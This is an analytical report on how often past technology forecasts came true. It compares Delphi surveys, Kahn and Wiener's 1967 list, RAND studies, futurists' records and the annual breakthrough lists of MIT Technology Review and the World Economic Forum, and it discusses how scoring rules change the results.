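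Kott and Perconti contrast this 14 percent with their own 0.76, but the comparison is not fair. As they mention, Fye and colleagues removed forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers, so the two studies hardly overlap in horizon, the number of years between a forecast and the date it predicts. The scoring rules differ even more. If a weapon forecast in 1995 for 2020 was ready by 2005, Kott and Perconti count the forecast as a success, but the 30 percent rule would count it as a failure because the weapon came before mid-2012.

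In the third round, accuracy did not fall with distance. Mullins found that about a third of forecasts succeeded, both at ten years and at more than twenty. Wider windows can't fully explain this, because even her ten-year forecasts, which had narrower windows, did more than twice as well as the long forecasts in the first round. The mix of forecasts had also changed. Open Philanthropy chose the documents partly for their analytical rigor, and they covered population, energy, natural resources and the economy as well as technology. Some of these, such as population, change slowly and are easier to project than an invention. Where a document gave a range of dates, Mullins also used that range as the window, however wide it was. The first two rounds are probably a better guide to technology alone, and in both, longer forecasts were less accurate.

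In all three rounds, forecasters who extrapolated trends did better than those who relied on expert opinion. Fye and colleagues found, however, that the events experts predicted were the most likely to have happened, although quantitative methods were more accurate about the date. Japan's surveys also rely on expert opinion, so this result is directly relevant to them.

The evidence that accuracy varies by field is weaker. New Space Economy reports that forecasts about computers, autonomous systems and robots did better than the rest. But Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes, including technology area, and found that only method and horizon had a statistically significant effect. In the third round, economic forecasts were the least accurate. Neither the 2012 nor the 2018 round produced a model that could predict which forecasts would succeed.

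Mullins also reports that long-term forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. She measures timing as the gap between the predicted and actual dates, so this comparison leaves out predicted events that have not happened yet, many of which will be very late if they happen at all.

She concludes that forecasts beat uninformed guesses for every method and time horizon. Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, does not find the comparison convincing. It is hard to say how often a random guess about an invention's date should succeed, because that depends on which dates the guesser considers. Chance is easier to define when every forecast is a yes or a no. Kott and Perconti describe a 1981 study of 18 possible developments in mental health care, which predicted that nine would occur and nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions (72 percent) had proved right. Someone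 tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in twenty, so even a rate similar to Japan's can be only modest evidence of skill when the list is short.

### How the scoring rules change the rate

The studies also treated vague forecasts differently. Open Philanthropy gives the example of a 1983 prediction that large corporate farms with absentee owners would not make up a significant number of farms by 2000, with no definition of "large" or "significant." The Japanese panels could have called such a forecast partially realized. Kott and Perconti would probably have dropped it before they started counting. Mullins kept nearly all such forecasts, using a standard lexicon to give vague terms fixed meanings so that she could pass or fail the forecasts. She excluded only eight, because they used words like "perhaps" or made claims about causes.

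| Study | Forecasts scored | Horizon | Vague forecasts | Timing rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, first five surveys | 4,320 | Up to about 30 years | Partly realized | Any time before grading | 18% fully, 71% at least partly |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | 20 to 29 years, mostly | Left out | Any time up to 2020 | About 70% fully, 81% at least half |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 | 1 to 20 years | Interpreted | Within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% up to 10 years, 14% beyond |
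| Mullins | 435 | 10 years or more | Interpreted by a lexicon | Within 30%, or the stated range | 34% at 10 years, 36% beyond 20 |

Counting partial successes, 71 percent of Japan's forecasts came true, similar to the 81 percent in Kott and Perconti's study. Neither study marked a forecast down for wrong timing if the technology had arrived by the time the forecast was judged. In both, forecasts about information technology were especially accurate, though in Japan only when counting full successes. Japan's shorter-range forecasts came true more often than its longer-range ones, as in the Tauri Group's first two rounds.

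Differences in timing rules and partial credit probably explain most of the gap between Japan's 71 percent and the 14 percent that Fye and colleagues found for long forecasts. Under the 30 percent rule, a forecast made in 1971 for 1983 had to come true between mid-1979 and mid-1986, whereas in Japan it could come true as late as 2009. The Tauri Group's own data support this explanation, because expert forecasts did better when the team checked only whether the event had happened than when it also checked the timing.

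It is harder to explain why about 70 percent of the military forecasts came fully true but only 18 percent of Japan's did. Part of the reason is the mix of subjects, since nearly half of Kott and Perconti's statements concerned information. But even in Japan's best field, communication, only 49 percent of the 1987 topics had come fully true by 2009, compared with at least 29 of the 38 military statements about information (76 percent). Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the judging standards. Kott and Perconti required only a single tested system anywhere in the world, whereas many Japanese topics required practical use or wide diffusion, and the panels could mark a vaguely worded topic as only partly realized.

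## What became of the technology lists of the 1960s and 1970s?

The best-known technology list of the 1960s is in Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000*. The book drew on research at the Hudson Institute, which Kahn co-founded in 1961. Muehlhauser quotes a biographer of Kahn who called the book the most important work in futurology. All 100 innovations on its list had the same deadline, the end of the century, so the list is simpler to score than the Japanese surveys, where each topic had its own date.

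### How the 100 innovations fared

Albright's panel of eight judges accepted about 45 of the 100. These are the four entries with the best ratings and the four with the worst:

| Best ratings | Worst ratings |
|---|---|
| Inexpensive, high-capacity communication, worldwide and local | Human hibernation for months or years |
| Pervasive business use of computers | Nuclear explosives for excavation, mining and power |
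| Direct satellite broadcasts to home receivers | Inexpensive, reasonably effective ground-based missile defense |
| Multiple applications for lasers and masers | Human hibernation for hours or days |

The laser entry, one of the best, took little foresight. Lasers had existed since 1960, so the prediction mainly required people to keep finding uses for them. The entry on civil nuclear explosions, one of the worst, may have deserved better, because the Soviet Union set off more than a hundred of them for purposes including excavation and sealing runaway gas wells. The judges presumably took "use" to mean routine use.

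The futurist Andy Hines wondered why Albright's figure was so low, since he and his colleagues had rated their own forecasts about two-thirds accurate. He graded the list himself, trying to be tough, and found that 49 entries had clearly occurred by 2000 and another 25 had come close. Hines had reason to hope for a higher number, so his 49 is good support for the panel's 45. Including near misses, his total is 74 percent, close to the 71 percent of Japanese topics that came at least partly true.

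Albright (2002) reports in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* that about 80 percent of the list's entries on computers and communication were correct, compared with 50 percent or less in the other eight fields, which included transportation, health, materials, defense and aerospace. If computers and communication supplied between 10 and 25 of the 100 entries, the rate for the other fields combined was between 33 and 41 percent. The list's overall rate is therefore somewhat too high for technologies outside computing and communication.

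Albright's explanation is that computing had trends a forecaster could already see in 1967. Computers were becoming more capable and cheaper, and lower costs let more people experiment with them, which kept the trends going. He advises forecasters to look for similar trends today.

The economist John Kay found that the failed forecasts used the same method. *The future is not what it used to be* (Kay, 1998) argues that anyone in 1966 who projected the past pace of change in materials, transport, drugs and ways of life would have expected far more than happened, and that the Hudson Institute did this. Such a projection would have been too low only in electronics. If Kay is right, Kahn and Wiener followed trends in every field, and the trends lasted in one and slowed in the others. Albright's advice then helps only a forecaster who can tell in advance which trends will last. Albright could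 reply that forecasters should look for falling cost, and that supersonic flight, for instance, never became cheap.

Not every miss was technical. Kay also mentions automated grocery and department stores, which were feasible by 1998 but which people didn't want.

### How sure were Kahn and Wiener?

Kahn and Wiener wrote that for each of their 100 innovations one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely before 2000, "usually long before", and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of these estimates. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 to come true. If so, their hit rate of 45 percent was about half what they expected, though it would have been respectable for a list of even bets. Untrained people do much better on general-knowledge questions, where they are right 70 to 80 percent of the time when they say they are 90 percent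 sure.

Muehlhauser also considers a milder reading. Kahn and Wiener may have meant only that 90 to 95 of the innovations had "a great likelihood" of arriving, meaning a probability of 65 to 90 percent. They should then have expected at least 59 to 86 of the innovations to arrive (90 × 0.65 and 95 × 0.90, rounded), even if none of the other entries did. They would still have been overconfident, but less severely.

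He prefers the stronger reading because of the book's second list, of 25 "less likely but important possibilities". Kahn and Wiener described these as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which means odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or a probability between 17 and 83 percent. If everything on the main list was more likely than everything on the second, each of the 100 innovations must have had a probability above 83 percent.

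This reasoning works only if the two lists don't overlap in likelihood. Kahn and Wiener could have meant that the 25 items on the second list were less likely as a group. They could also have used the factor of five to express how unsure they were about the odds, in which case no item on the second list had to reach 83 percent. If the main list averaged 75 percent and the second averaged 50 percent, the main list would still be substantially likelier.

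On a strict count, Kahn and Wiener were overconfident under either reading. They look well calibrated if near misses count as hits, because Hines's total is then 74, within the 59 to 86 that the milder reading implies. But they expected most of these innovations long before 2000, so it is hard to credit them for ones that had only come close by then.

I think the overconfidence is well established but its size isn't.

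The size of the gap matters to anyone who wants to correct new claims by the same factor. Going from 95 hits to 45 cuts a claim by about half, while going from 59 to 45 cuts it by only about a quarter. The 100 entries also amount to fewer than 100 separate tests since, according to Kay, a single mistaken assumption about growth caused many of them to fail.

Muehlhauser also cautions that much of the list's wording is vague, and that it is hard to tell which forecasts were bold and which were obvious because nobody in 1967 asked other experts how likely each innovation was.

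RAND's 1964 study allows a rough comparison with a few of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts. Its science panel ranked long-duration coma near the bottom of 31 possible breakthroughs, below education by recording information directly on the brain, which had a median date of 2600. Three years later, Kahn and Wiener listed months-long hibernation as very likely by 2000. But RAND's experts made the same mistake as Kahn and Wiener on missile defense, expecting ground-launched missiles to be quite effective against intercontinental missiles by 1984.

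### RAND's pictures of 1984 and 2000

Gordon and Helmer combined their panels' forecasts into short descriptions of the future. The panels expected that by 1984 there would be a permanent base on the Moon, astronauts would have flown past Mars and Venus, and translating machines would be helping people communicate worldwide. By 2000, they expected people to have landed on Mars and fusion to be a source of energy. None of these space forecasts came true, fusion power still hasn't arrived, and good machine translation came decades late.

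These descriptions sound much more certain than the panels were. Gordon and Helmer wrote that each development "will have" happened, but they relied on median dates, by which the typical expert gave an item only an even chance. Ten independent items with even odds would all come true about one time in a thousand. Some items had earlier medians and therefore better odds, but it was still unlikely that all of them would happen.

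The largest later check is Mullins's, in which 11 of 61 forecasts succeeded. Her 30 percent rule is a harsh test for even-odds dates, because a panel can give such dates honestly and still often miss the window the rule allows. The median for fusion power was 1986, so the window runs from roughly 1979 to 1993, but a quarter of the experts gave 2000 or later.

A fairer test is to count how many items had arrived by their median dates, which should be about half. The items with early dates did well. Global satellite communication had a median of 1968, and effective oral contraception, which was already on sale in 1964, had a median of 1970. Four harder items had later medians:

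- controlled fusion power (1986);
- limited control of regional weather (1990);
- general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases (1994);
- commercial ballistic transport around the globe (2000).

None of the four had arrived by 2000, and none has arrived since. If each had an independent 50% chance, all four would fail one time in sixteen, so this is only modest evidence that the experts were too optimistic about difficult technologies.

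The space panel agreed closely about events in the next 15 years. Gordon and Helmer thought this reflected the firm timetable that space specialists expected to keep. The experts were therefore largely agreeing on a government plan. While the United States kept to that plan, forecasts such as orbital rendezvous and a Moon landing came true. After the country cut its space budget, later steps such as a lunar base did not follow. The panels were also not a broad sample of opinion, since 42 of the 82 respondents were RAND staff or consultants.

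*The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, a later paper on studies of this kind, argues that people should judge forecasts by how well they separate genuine uncertainty from avoidable uncertainty. The RAND study did this well for ballistic transport, where the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to "never", so a planner could see that the experts didn't know. It did badly for fusion, since three quarters of the experts gave it at least an even chance by 2000.

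### *The Futurist* grades itself

Edward Cornish, long-time editor of the World Future Society's magazine *The Futurist*, found a much higher success rate for forecasts the magazine had published in the same year as Kahn and Wiener's. In 1997 he reviewed 34 forecasts from a 1967 issue and judged 23 right and 11 wrong, a success rate of 68 percent, as Hines reports in *How accurate are your forecasts*.

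If both sets of forecasts had the same underlying hit rate, a gap as wide as 68 versus 45 percent would arise by chance only about one time in forty. Either the magazine's forecasts were easier or Cornish judged more leniently than Albright's panel, and he had a stake in the result.

Hines's article offers some evidence that forecasters rate their own forecasts generously. He rated 107 forecasts for 2025 that he had helped write, then asked fellow futurists to rate them. His average was 4.05 out of 5, and theirs was 3.42. He gave the higher score in eight of the nine categories. Graders from outside the profession might have been even stricter.

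Hines rated 66 percent of his own forecasts "on track" and notes that this is close to Cornish's 68 percent. But Cornish was grading outcomes, while Hines was guessing in 2009 how things would stand in 2025. Several of the "on track" forecasts had plainly failed by the end of that year. Advanced nations have not all introduced online voting, fuel cells are not a predominant source of energy, and nobody irrigates deserts with water from Antarctic icebergs.

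An outsider's grading of another magazine list gave a lower figure. The essay *Welcome to the Future* scores nine sets of old predictions, including 80 innovations that Playboy promised in January 1980 for the coming decade. About twenty years later, 39 of them (49 percent), including sugar snap peas and the personal computer, had arrived in something like the expected form. The grading was lenient, and many of the products were already on the way when Playboy published the list.

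### Machines and their effects

In Wise's study of an earlier period, 1890 to 1940, fewer than half of the predictions were accurate, a rate similar to Albright's. Predictors' general technical expertise was at best weakly related to their accuracy, and expertise in the particular subject was unrelated to it.

Delphi surveys depend on experts knowing more than other people, which Wise's result calls into question. Japan's experts could clearly tell nearer technologies from more distant ones, but perhaps any well-informed person could have done the same. Wise also found that predictions of no change were about as accurate as predictions of change, so a sceptic who always predicted no change would have had no clear advantage.

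He found that people predict a technology's effects less accurately than they predict whether the technology will arrive. This is partly because an effect usually requires the technology to arrive first. If half of all predicted technologies arrive, and two thirds of those have the predicted effect, only a third of the predictions about effects will come true, even though people were fairly good at judging the effects of the technologies that did arrive.

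Effects are also harder to check. Almost everyone on RAND's automation panel thought unemployment from automation was a very serious problem. A third expected social upheaval, while the majority thought measures such as retraining would prevent severe disruption. If no upheaval follows, anyone checking the forecasts still has to work out whether the measures succeeded or the danger was never that great.

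*Futurism's Track Record* gives a similar account, based on its author's impressions from reading many old predictions. Futurists were fairly good at predicting what would become feasible, often too optimistic about when, and poor at foreseeing long-term social consequences. But educated opinion at the time almost always greatly underestimated what would become feasible, so a low score for the futurists doesn't show that their more cautious contemporaries were right.

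### Two readings of individual futurists

People who have graded individual futurists disagree about how good their records are. Karnofsky (2022), in *The track record of futurists seems ... fine*, takes the more favorable view. He asked Arb Research, a consultancy, to score nonfiction predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose these writers because they had made predictions about things somewhat like advances in AI, had probably thought about those predictions with some care, and were not famous merely for having been right. He concluded that they "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

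The programmer Dan Luu checked the predictions of futurists from a Wikipedia list and found their records very poor. He rates Ray Kurzweil's predictions 7 percent accurate, Michio Kaku's 3 percent and Patrick Dixon's 10 percent, and considers most of the others' predictions too vague or too far in the future to score. Kurzweil claims 86 percent accuracy, counting 115 of his 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as essentially correct. Luu got his 7 percent figure by checking a list that a supporter had cited as evidence for Kurzweil's claim.

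Karnofsky and Luu judged largely different people, so both could be right. *Welcome to the Future* gives Clarke's 1963 chart of the future 39 percent and Heinlein's 1950 predictions 37 percent. Those figures fit Karnofsky's verdict and are not far below Albright's result for Kahn and Wiener.

The scoring is uncertain. Arb gave two points for a prediction that was clearly right, one for an ambiguous case or a near miss, and none for a clear failure. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model apply the same rule to an article by Asimov. The model's scores were generally lower than Arb's, and even after Spicer adjusted the instructions to bring them closer, they matched on only seven of the ten predictions that both had identified. Gavin Leech, who worked on the Arb study, says he often smirked at a claim from the period and then realized that it had come true under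 a different name, which is a reason to be careful with harsh grades.

Luu also argues that the better predictors he studied knew their subjects deeply and learned from their mistakes, while the poor ones applied one big idea to everything. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil extrapolated a trend to predict that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. By 2016 he had moved the date to 2029. Luu's view that deep knowledge helps conflicts with Wise's finding that expertise in a subject made no difference. Luu admits that he picked his successful predictors from memory, which may have biased the comparison. Wise's result therefore deserves more weight, although it comes from a much earlier period.

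## What became of the annual lists of breakthrough technologies?

Kahn and Wiener made a single list for a date more than thirty years away. MIT Technology Review, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's magazine, and the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting of political and business leaders, now each publish a list of ten technologies nearly every year. They mostly choose technologies that somebody has already demonstrated.

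The magazine published its first list in January 2001 and has published one every year since 2003. It counted the January 2026 list as the 25th, which brought the total to 250 technologies.

### How the magazine and the Forum choose

MIT Technology Review's editors choose the technologies. In 2001 they looked for ten emerging fields that would have "a profound impact on the economy and how we live and work", according to a notice on the data-mining site KDnuggets, and chose one researcher to represent each. By 2015 the emphasis had shifted to recent results. Pontin (2015), then the magazine's editor, describes the ten in *On 10 Breakthrough Technologies* as the greatest breakthroughs of the previous months, those likely to have the broadest impact on commerce, medicine and society. The magazine's later *10 breakthrough technologies* adds that they should have staying power.

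None of these statements sets a deadline or specifies how much impact is enough. Duarte and Zhang (2025) reviewed the lists in *techno-optimism and the flop* and found that the only consistent question behind the choices was whether a technology could "change our lives".

The Forum's first list came out in February 2012. The World Economic Forum's *The top 10 emerging technologies for 2012* (2012) explains that one of its expert councils had asked members of the whole network which trends would have the greatest impact on the world in the near future. The procedure is now much more elaborate. Sarkar and Thomas (2025), in *How our Top 10 Emerging Technologies are chosen*, give three criteria:

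- *novelty*, meaning that early adoption has begun but widespread use has not;
- *impact*, meaning potential for significant benefit to society and the economy;
- *depth*, meaning that several organizations are developing the technology and interest in it is broad and sustained.

For its 2026 list, the World Economic Forum replaced its expert survey with language models, which generated more than 1,200 nominations. According to the methodology in *Top 10 Emerging Technologies of 2026* (2026), the organizers cut these to about 80, partly by measuring how often each technology appeared in research articles over ten years. Researchers helped reduce the 80 to 20, and an advisory council voted on those. The 20 also received a business score based on funding (45 percent), the density of active companies (30 percent) and recent acceleration (25 percent).

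These rules nearly guarantee that the listed technologies will arrive. The prompts instructed the models to leave out theoretical proposals, and the novelty criterion requires a technology to have early users. The World Economic Forum (2026) reports that many of the 2026 picks are already in commercial use. A high arrival rate for such a list would reflect the entry requirements more than foresight, so the interesting outcomes are adoption and transformation. In its announcement, *Next Wave of Emerging Technologies Could Bring Energy, Healthcare and Infrastructure Development* (2026), the Forum expects the ten 2026 picks to "scale within five years", but it doesn't define "scale" numerically.

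### Funk's count of sales

Jeffrey Funk, who studies the economics of new technologies, independently assessed the magazine's early lists. He used sales data gathered in 2014 to measure the market for each of the 40 technologies named in 2001, 2003, 2004 and 2005. Four of the 40, or 10 percent, had markets above $10 billion. Funk also named large markets that the lists had missed. For example, the ten entries for 2001 include neither smartphones nor social networks.

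Sales are a useful measure because they don't depend on how a judge reads a vague sentence, and customers seldom spend $10 billion on something that doesn't work. But a large market isn't the same as arrival, adoption or transformation. Many working technologies sell for less than $10 billion a year. A technology could also pass Funk's test without transforming anything, since $10 billion was only about 1/8,000 of the world's economic output in 2014.

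The measure works especially badly for medicine, where prices and patient numbers vary widely. Duarte and Zhang describe the malaria vaccine, which the magazine picked in 2022, as meant to reduce disease in poor regions. Its buyers are poor countries and their donors, so it may never have a large market even if it saves many lives. Medicines are also slow to reach patients. The 2004 list included drugs that silence genes through RNA interference, and American regulators approved the first of these in 2018, four years after Funk's data.

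Sales figures also miss technologies that are built into other products. A column in MIT Technology Review describes gallium arsenide, which the press promoted for years as a replacement for silicon in computer chips. It was too expensive for that, but it became a key material in the high-speed chips inside cell phones, and people who buy the phones don't know they are paying for it. Software is even harder to count, because a retailer that mines its own sales records, or a search company that gives away translation to attract users, may add little to the recorded market for either technology.

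Some errors could make the lists look better. "Data mining" is a broad label, so its sales figures depend on which products the person compiling them includes. But most of these problems probably lower the count, as does the timing of Funk's data, which came only nine to thirteen years after the lists.

Funk's later writing shows the danger of judging early. In 2019, in *What's Behind Technological Hype?* (Issues in Science and Technology), he included electric vehicles among the overhyped technologies and noted that their market share remained modest. By 2024, more than one in five new cars sold worldwide was electric or a plug-in hybrid.

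His 10 percent is best understood as the share of picks that had a large market of their own after about a decade. A rate that low does not necessarily reflect badly on the magazine. MIT Technology Review's *Editor's letter* (2020) says that venture capitalists, who choose technologies for a living, choose wrongly nine times out of ten. Investors can tolerate that rate because one great success pays for many failures. A reader who wants early notice of a few important technologies could tolerate it too, but someone who wants to know how likely a particular pick is to succeed should take it seriously.

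### The 2001 list, graded twice

The first list has had the most time to come true. David Rotman, the magazine's editor at large, revisited it in 2021. According to a summary in 3M Health Information Systems' *AI Talk*, brain-machine interfaces and flexible transistors had failed, while data mining and natural language processing had thrived. Duarte and Zhang find the exercise useful but complain that it drew no lessons for future lists.

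The table grades all ten entries as of the date of Funk's data and again as of 2026, using the same definitions of arrival and adoption as for the earlier lists. The grades are judgments, and some could reasonably be reversed. The descriptions of the first two entries and of robot design are based on *Plastic chips, brain machines* (Fried 2000), a news report published just before the issue's cover date.

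| Entry | What it was to do | Arrived by 2014 | Adopted by 2014 | Arrived by 2026 | Adopted by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-machine interfaces | Let the brain control artificial limbs | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Flexible transistors | Make computer chips from plastic | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Data mining | Find unexpected patterns in databases | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Digital rights management | Control the copying of digital works | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
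| Biometrics | Identify people by face or fingerprint | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Natural language processing | Let computers handle ordinary language | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Microphotonics | Steer light with tiny structures | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Untangling code | Make complex programs easier to change | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Robot design | Have robots build more powerful robots | No | No | No | No |
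| Microfluidics | Run laboratory tests on a chip | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Total** | | **8** | **2** | **9** | **5** |

Brain-machine interfaces have progressed a long way without being adopted. The magazine's entry, *TR 10* (Regalado, 2001), opened with Belle, an owl monkey whose implants recorded about 90 neurons as she reached for a button. By 2012 paralysed volunteers had moved robotic arms by thought. The Economist's *Using thought to control machines* (2018) describes William Kochevar, who was paralysed below the shoulders but could feed himself with his own hand, partly thanks to electrodes that stimulated his arm muscles.

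3M's summary is therefore too harsh in describing the field as in "pretty much" the same state in 2021 as in 2001. But few of the people who might benefit have an implant. Miguel Nicolelis, the neurobiologist who represented the field on the list, had hoped for faster progress. In a follow-up some years later, he told MIT Technology Review that his system was close to restoring mobility to paralysed patients through a robotic exoskeleton.

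Sceptics of the list were also sometimes wrong. In December 2000 a reader commenting on Techdirt's *Top Ten Emerging Technology Areas* (2000) wanted to start a fund that would bet against every entry. He singled out brain-machine interfaces ("Sure; any day now"), digital rights management, which he expected to be a temporary phase, and data mining, which he called the emperor's new clothes. On adoption, he was right about brain-machine interfaces and wrong about the other two. Music shops largely gave up copy protection, but the large video streaming services all use it.

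The grade for untangling code depends on whether a technology has to be widely adopted or only has to exist. The entry described a way of writing programs that keeps a feature such as security in one place instead of scattering it through the code. The tools existed by 2014, and some programmers use them, but most write programs in other ways. In robot design, researchers have had computers design and manufacture simple machines, which is far short of robots that build better robots.

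The 2014 grade for microfluidics is probably the most debatable. Chips that move tiny amounts of liquid were common in DNA sequencing by then, so a judge who thought mainly of sequencing laboratories would have passed it. But a pass in this table requires wider use, including in hospital tests.

Whether a pick counts as adopted also depends on how closely the successful version has to match the original. Many phone screens now have transistors on plastic, and data centers send much of their traffic through tiny optical devices. But cheap plastic chips have not become common, and neither have the photonic crystals (materials patterned to control light) that the magazine featured under microphotonics. Counting flexible transistors and microphotonics as adopted based on their names alone would raise the 2026 total from five to seven.

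### What natural language processing does to the count

Natural language processing is the only entry whose arrival grade changes between 2014 and 2026. The 2014 grade of "no" is strict, since people could already dictate messages to their phones and translate web pages, and the Japanese panels would probably have called that partial realization. But computers could not yet hold a conversation or reliably carry out a request in ordinary words. In a 2020 letter, the magazine's editor regretted that the magazine had believed the claim, in a 2009 profile of Siri, that the assistant would be a "do engine" able to book a restaurant or a flight. By 2026 chatbots could converse on almost any subject, and hundreds of millions of people were using them.

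This changes the total surprisingly little. Without natural language processing, eight of the remaining nine entries had arrived at both dates, and adoption rose from two of nine to four of nine. Language processing counts the same as copy protection, though it is the most likely of the ten to transform society. Someone who scored the list in 2014 could have dismissed this entry, the most important one, and still reported an arrival rate within ten points of the later figure.

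The editors deserve some credit for the choice, but perhaps not much. Researchers had been working on machine translation since the 1950s, so the field was not new in 2001. The entry also named a field instead of a method, which helped the prediction survive when the methods changed almost completely over the next two decades. The editor claims in a letter that the magazine has been "pretty good" at big trends, such as data mining, natural language processing and microfluidics, and "not so great" at specific products. Some of that difference may be skill at spotting trends, but a whole field also has many more ways to succeed than one product.

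In a 2019 article, Funk complained that technology magazines forecast essentially the same technologies each year under different names. The magazine's language-related picks are a good example: natural language processing in 2001, universal translation in 2004, a profile of Siri in 2009, deep learning (the method behind most current AI) in 2013 and the language model GPT-3 in 2021. A tally of all 250 picks could therefore count what is largely one success about five times. The Forum removes earlier picks from its nominations, which should reduce this problem in its lists.

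Entries on a single list can overlap too. A copy of the 2001 data-mining entry, *MIT technology review Data Mining* (2007), describes laboratories using natural language processing and word counts to find relationships in large collections of text. Success in either data mining or natural language processing made success in the other more likely.

### Why some picks failed

Fábio Duarte and James Scott taught a course at MIT on failed technologies from the magazine's lists, and Duarte wrote about it for the magazine in January 2026. *Flipping Flops*, an announcement from MIT's urban studies department, describes the article as an account of why some breakthroughs failed and how to turn the failures around. The cases include Social TV, Project Loon and an app store for DNA.

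In two of those cases, people got the promised benefit from something else. Social TV, a 2010 pick, was meant to let viewers talk about programmes with friends online while they watched, but people could already do that on Twitter, according to the magazine's 2020 editor's letter. Project Loon, a 2015 pick, was Google's plan to bring the internet to remote areas with high-altitude balloons. Google closed it in 2021, but Duarte and Zhang observe that other companies, most notably the satellite service Starlink, have continued to pursue the same goal.

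The DNA app store, from the 2016 list, was meant to let customers have their DNA sequenced once and then buy separate apps to interpret it. The sequencing worked, and a company called Helix opened such a store, but within a few years it had shifted its business from consumers to health systems. The most likely explanation is that too few people wanted to keep buying interpretations of their genes.

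Duarte and Zhang also describe other kinds of failure. Nano Healing, from 2007, was supposed to close wounds instantly at accident sites and in surgery, but they see no sign of the large reduction in deaths expected from it. Car-to-Car Communication, from 2015, was meant to let vehicles exchange data, but self-driving cars have progressed without it. Facebook's Timeline, from 2012, was very widely adopted and then faded, so its grade depends on the year it is assessed.

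These examples were chosen because they failed, so they can't show how often picks fail. In Japan's surveys, too, some topics failed only because a rival technology met the same need.

Duarte and Zhang propose that the magazine name a goal for each technology, such as easier work or less disease in poor regions. They also want it to examine its failures for bias, for example towards drugs that did well in early trials or products that suit its readers. Naming goals would improve scoring by letting a scorer grade the technology and the goal separately. But it could also make the lists look better than they are, because many goals are so broad that the world makes some progress towards them in any decade, whether or not the chosen technology contributes.

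MIT Technology Review can be generous when it checks its own predictions. Its *10 Breakthrough Technologies of 2016* (2017) reviewed a list of technologies that were supposed to change the world "over the next few years". It reported that the predicted major progress on gene-edited immune cells against cancer had come about. Its first piece of evidence was that American scientists had received permission to start using the technique, but permission to begin a study does not show that a treatment works.

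### The Forum's record

No one appears to have systematically scored the Forum's past lists, but its writers make strong claims for them. Keenan (2023) writes that past editions "have proven true", and Sarkar and Thomas say that the method has repeatedly identified technologies that went on to create "system change". Their two examples are the gene-editing tool CRISPR, from the 2015 list, and mRNA vaccines, from 2017. The Forum published twelve lists before 2025, with about 120 entries in total, so two examples are almost no evidence of the overall success rate.

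The vaccine example is a good one, since the first mRNA vaccines reached the public three years after the listing. The CRISPR example is weaker. The World Economic Forum's *Top 10 Emerging Technologies of 2025* (2025) says that CRISPR seemed like a theoretical breakthrough in 2015 and later enabled precise vaccine development during the pandemic. But researchers had been editing human cells with it since 2013, and the main COVID-19 vaccines did not depend on it. CRISPR's great importance in laboratories and the treatment it has produced for sickle cell disease would have been better evidence.

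A more informative look back is *Emerging technologies*, in which Keenan and Whiting (2021) discuss nine picks, one from each list between 2012 and 2020. Their own descriptions support adoption for only two of them, wearable electronics and genomic vaccines. The other seven were still waiting for something:

- Electric aircraft needed better batteries.
- Self-healing concrete had to satisfy the construction industry's standards.
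- Large-scale production of chemicals by engineered microbes was not yet economically viable.
- Social robots still had to learn to interpret human behaviour.
- Gene editing had reached only some patients.
- Personalized medicine was expected to match drugs to patients in another five to ten years.
- Conversational AI, from the 2018 list, faced what a Microsoft executive called significant hurdles.

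Conversational AI has since come into wide use, so by 2026 the count was three of nine. The Forum chose these nine for an article about how its picks had changed the world, so the rate for all 90 may well be lower.

The Forum's first list can be graded by the same rule as the magazine's, though its entries are even broader. All ten had arrived in some form by 2026, and most already had when the list was published. The fourth, the design of materials at the nanoscale, had begun to arrive by the council's own account. *Global Agenda Council on Emerging Technologies Identifies Top Technology Trends* (Bergeson, 2012) quotes the council's statement that such materials were "already showing novel and unique features".

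Four of the ten had been widely adopted by 2026: software that sorts and filters information, wireless power (mainly for charging phones), energy-dense batteries and educational technology. The other six were synthetic biology, new methods for growing more food, nanoscale materials, computer models of biological systems, the use of carbon dioxide as a raw material, and personalized medicine. Each has real uses, but most of the people or industries it was meant for do not yet rely on it. The biological models might also count as widely adopted under a looser standard, because many biologists now use software to predict the shapes of proteins.

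Four of the ten entries on the Forum's list had been adopted after 14 years, compared with two of ten on the magazine's first list after 13. The Forum's entries were broader, which should have made adoption more likely, and with ten entries on each list, a difference of two could easily be chance.

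## What do tallies of consultants' charts and market forecasts show?

Nearly every summer, the American research and consulting firm Gartner publishes a chart that places dozens of new technologies along a curve it calls the Hype Cycle. The curve rises steeply, collapses and then partly recovers. A magazine usually names a technology once, but a technology can stay on Gartner's chart for years, so researchers can follow it from one edition to the next.

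Gartner draws such charts for many fields, and most of the checks use its chart for emerging technologies, which began in 1995. The technologies on it clearly count as heralded. For the 2016 edition, Gartner (2016) narrowed more than 2,000 technologies to a short list that it thought could give companies a large competitive advantage within five to ten years.

### The curve

The Hype Cycle has five stages. At the *innovation trigger*, a demonstration or launch attracts publicity. Enthusiasm carries the technology to the *peak of inflated expectations*, and disappointing results drop it into the *trough of disillusionment*. On the *slope of enlightenment*, early users work out what it is good for. It goes mainstream at the *plateau of productivity*, where expectations are below the peak but well above where they started.

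The plateau is roughly what this report calls adoption, and no stage corresponds to transformation. Arrival usually comes earlier than the plateau, because a technology has to exist before it can disappoint buyers.

Read literally, the curve predicts that every technology on it will disappoint and then recover. David Gerard, a critic of cryptocurrencies, complains that bitcoin's advocates use it as proof that any slump is temporary. He traces the idea to a 1992 article by Howard Fosdick, who observed that publicity for a technology peaks well before the technology becomes useful. Fosdick expected only some technologies to go on growing, but when the Gartner analyst Jackie Fenn adapted his graph in 1995, her version showed all of them recovering.

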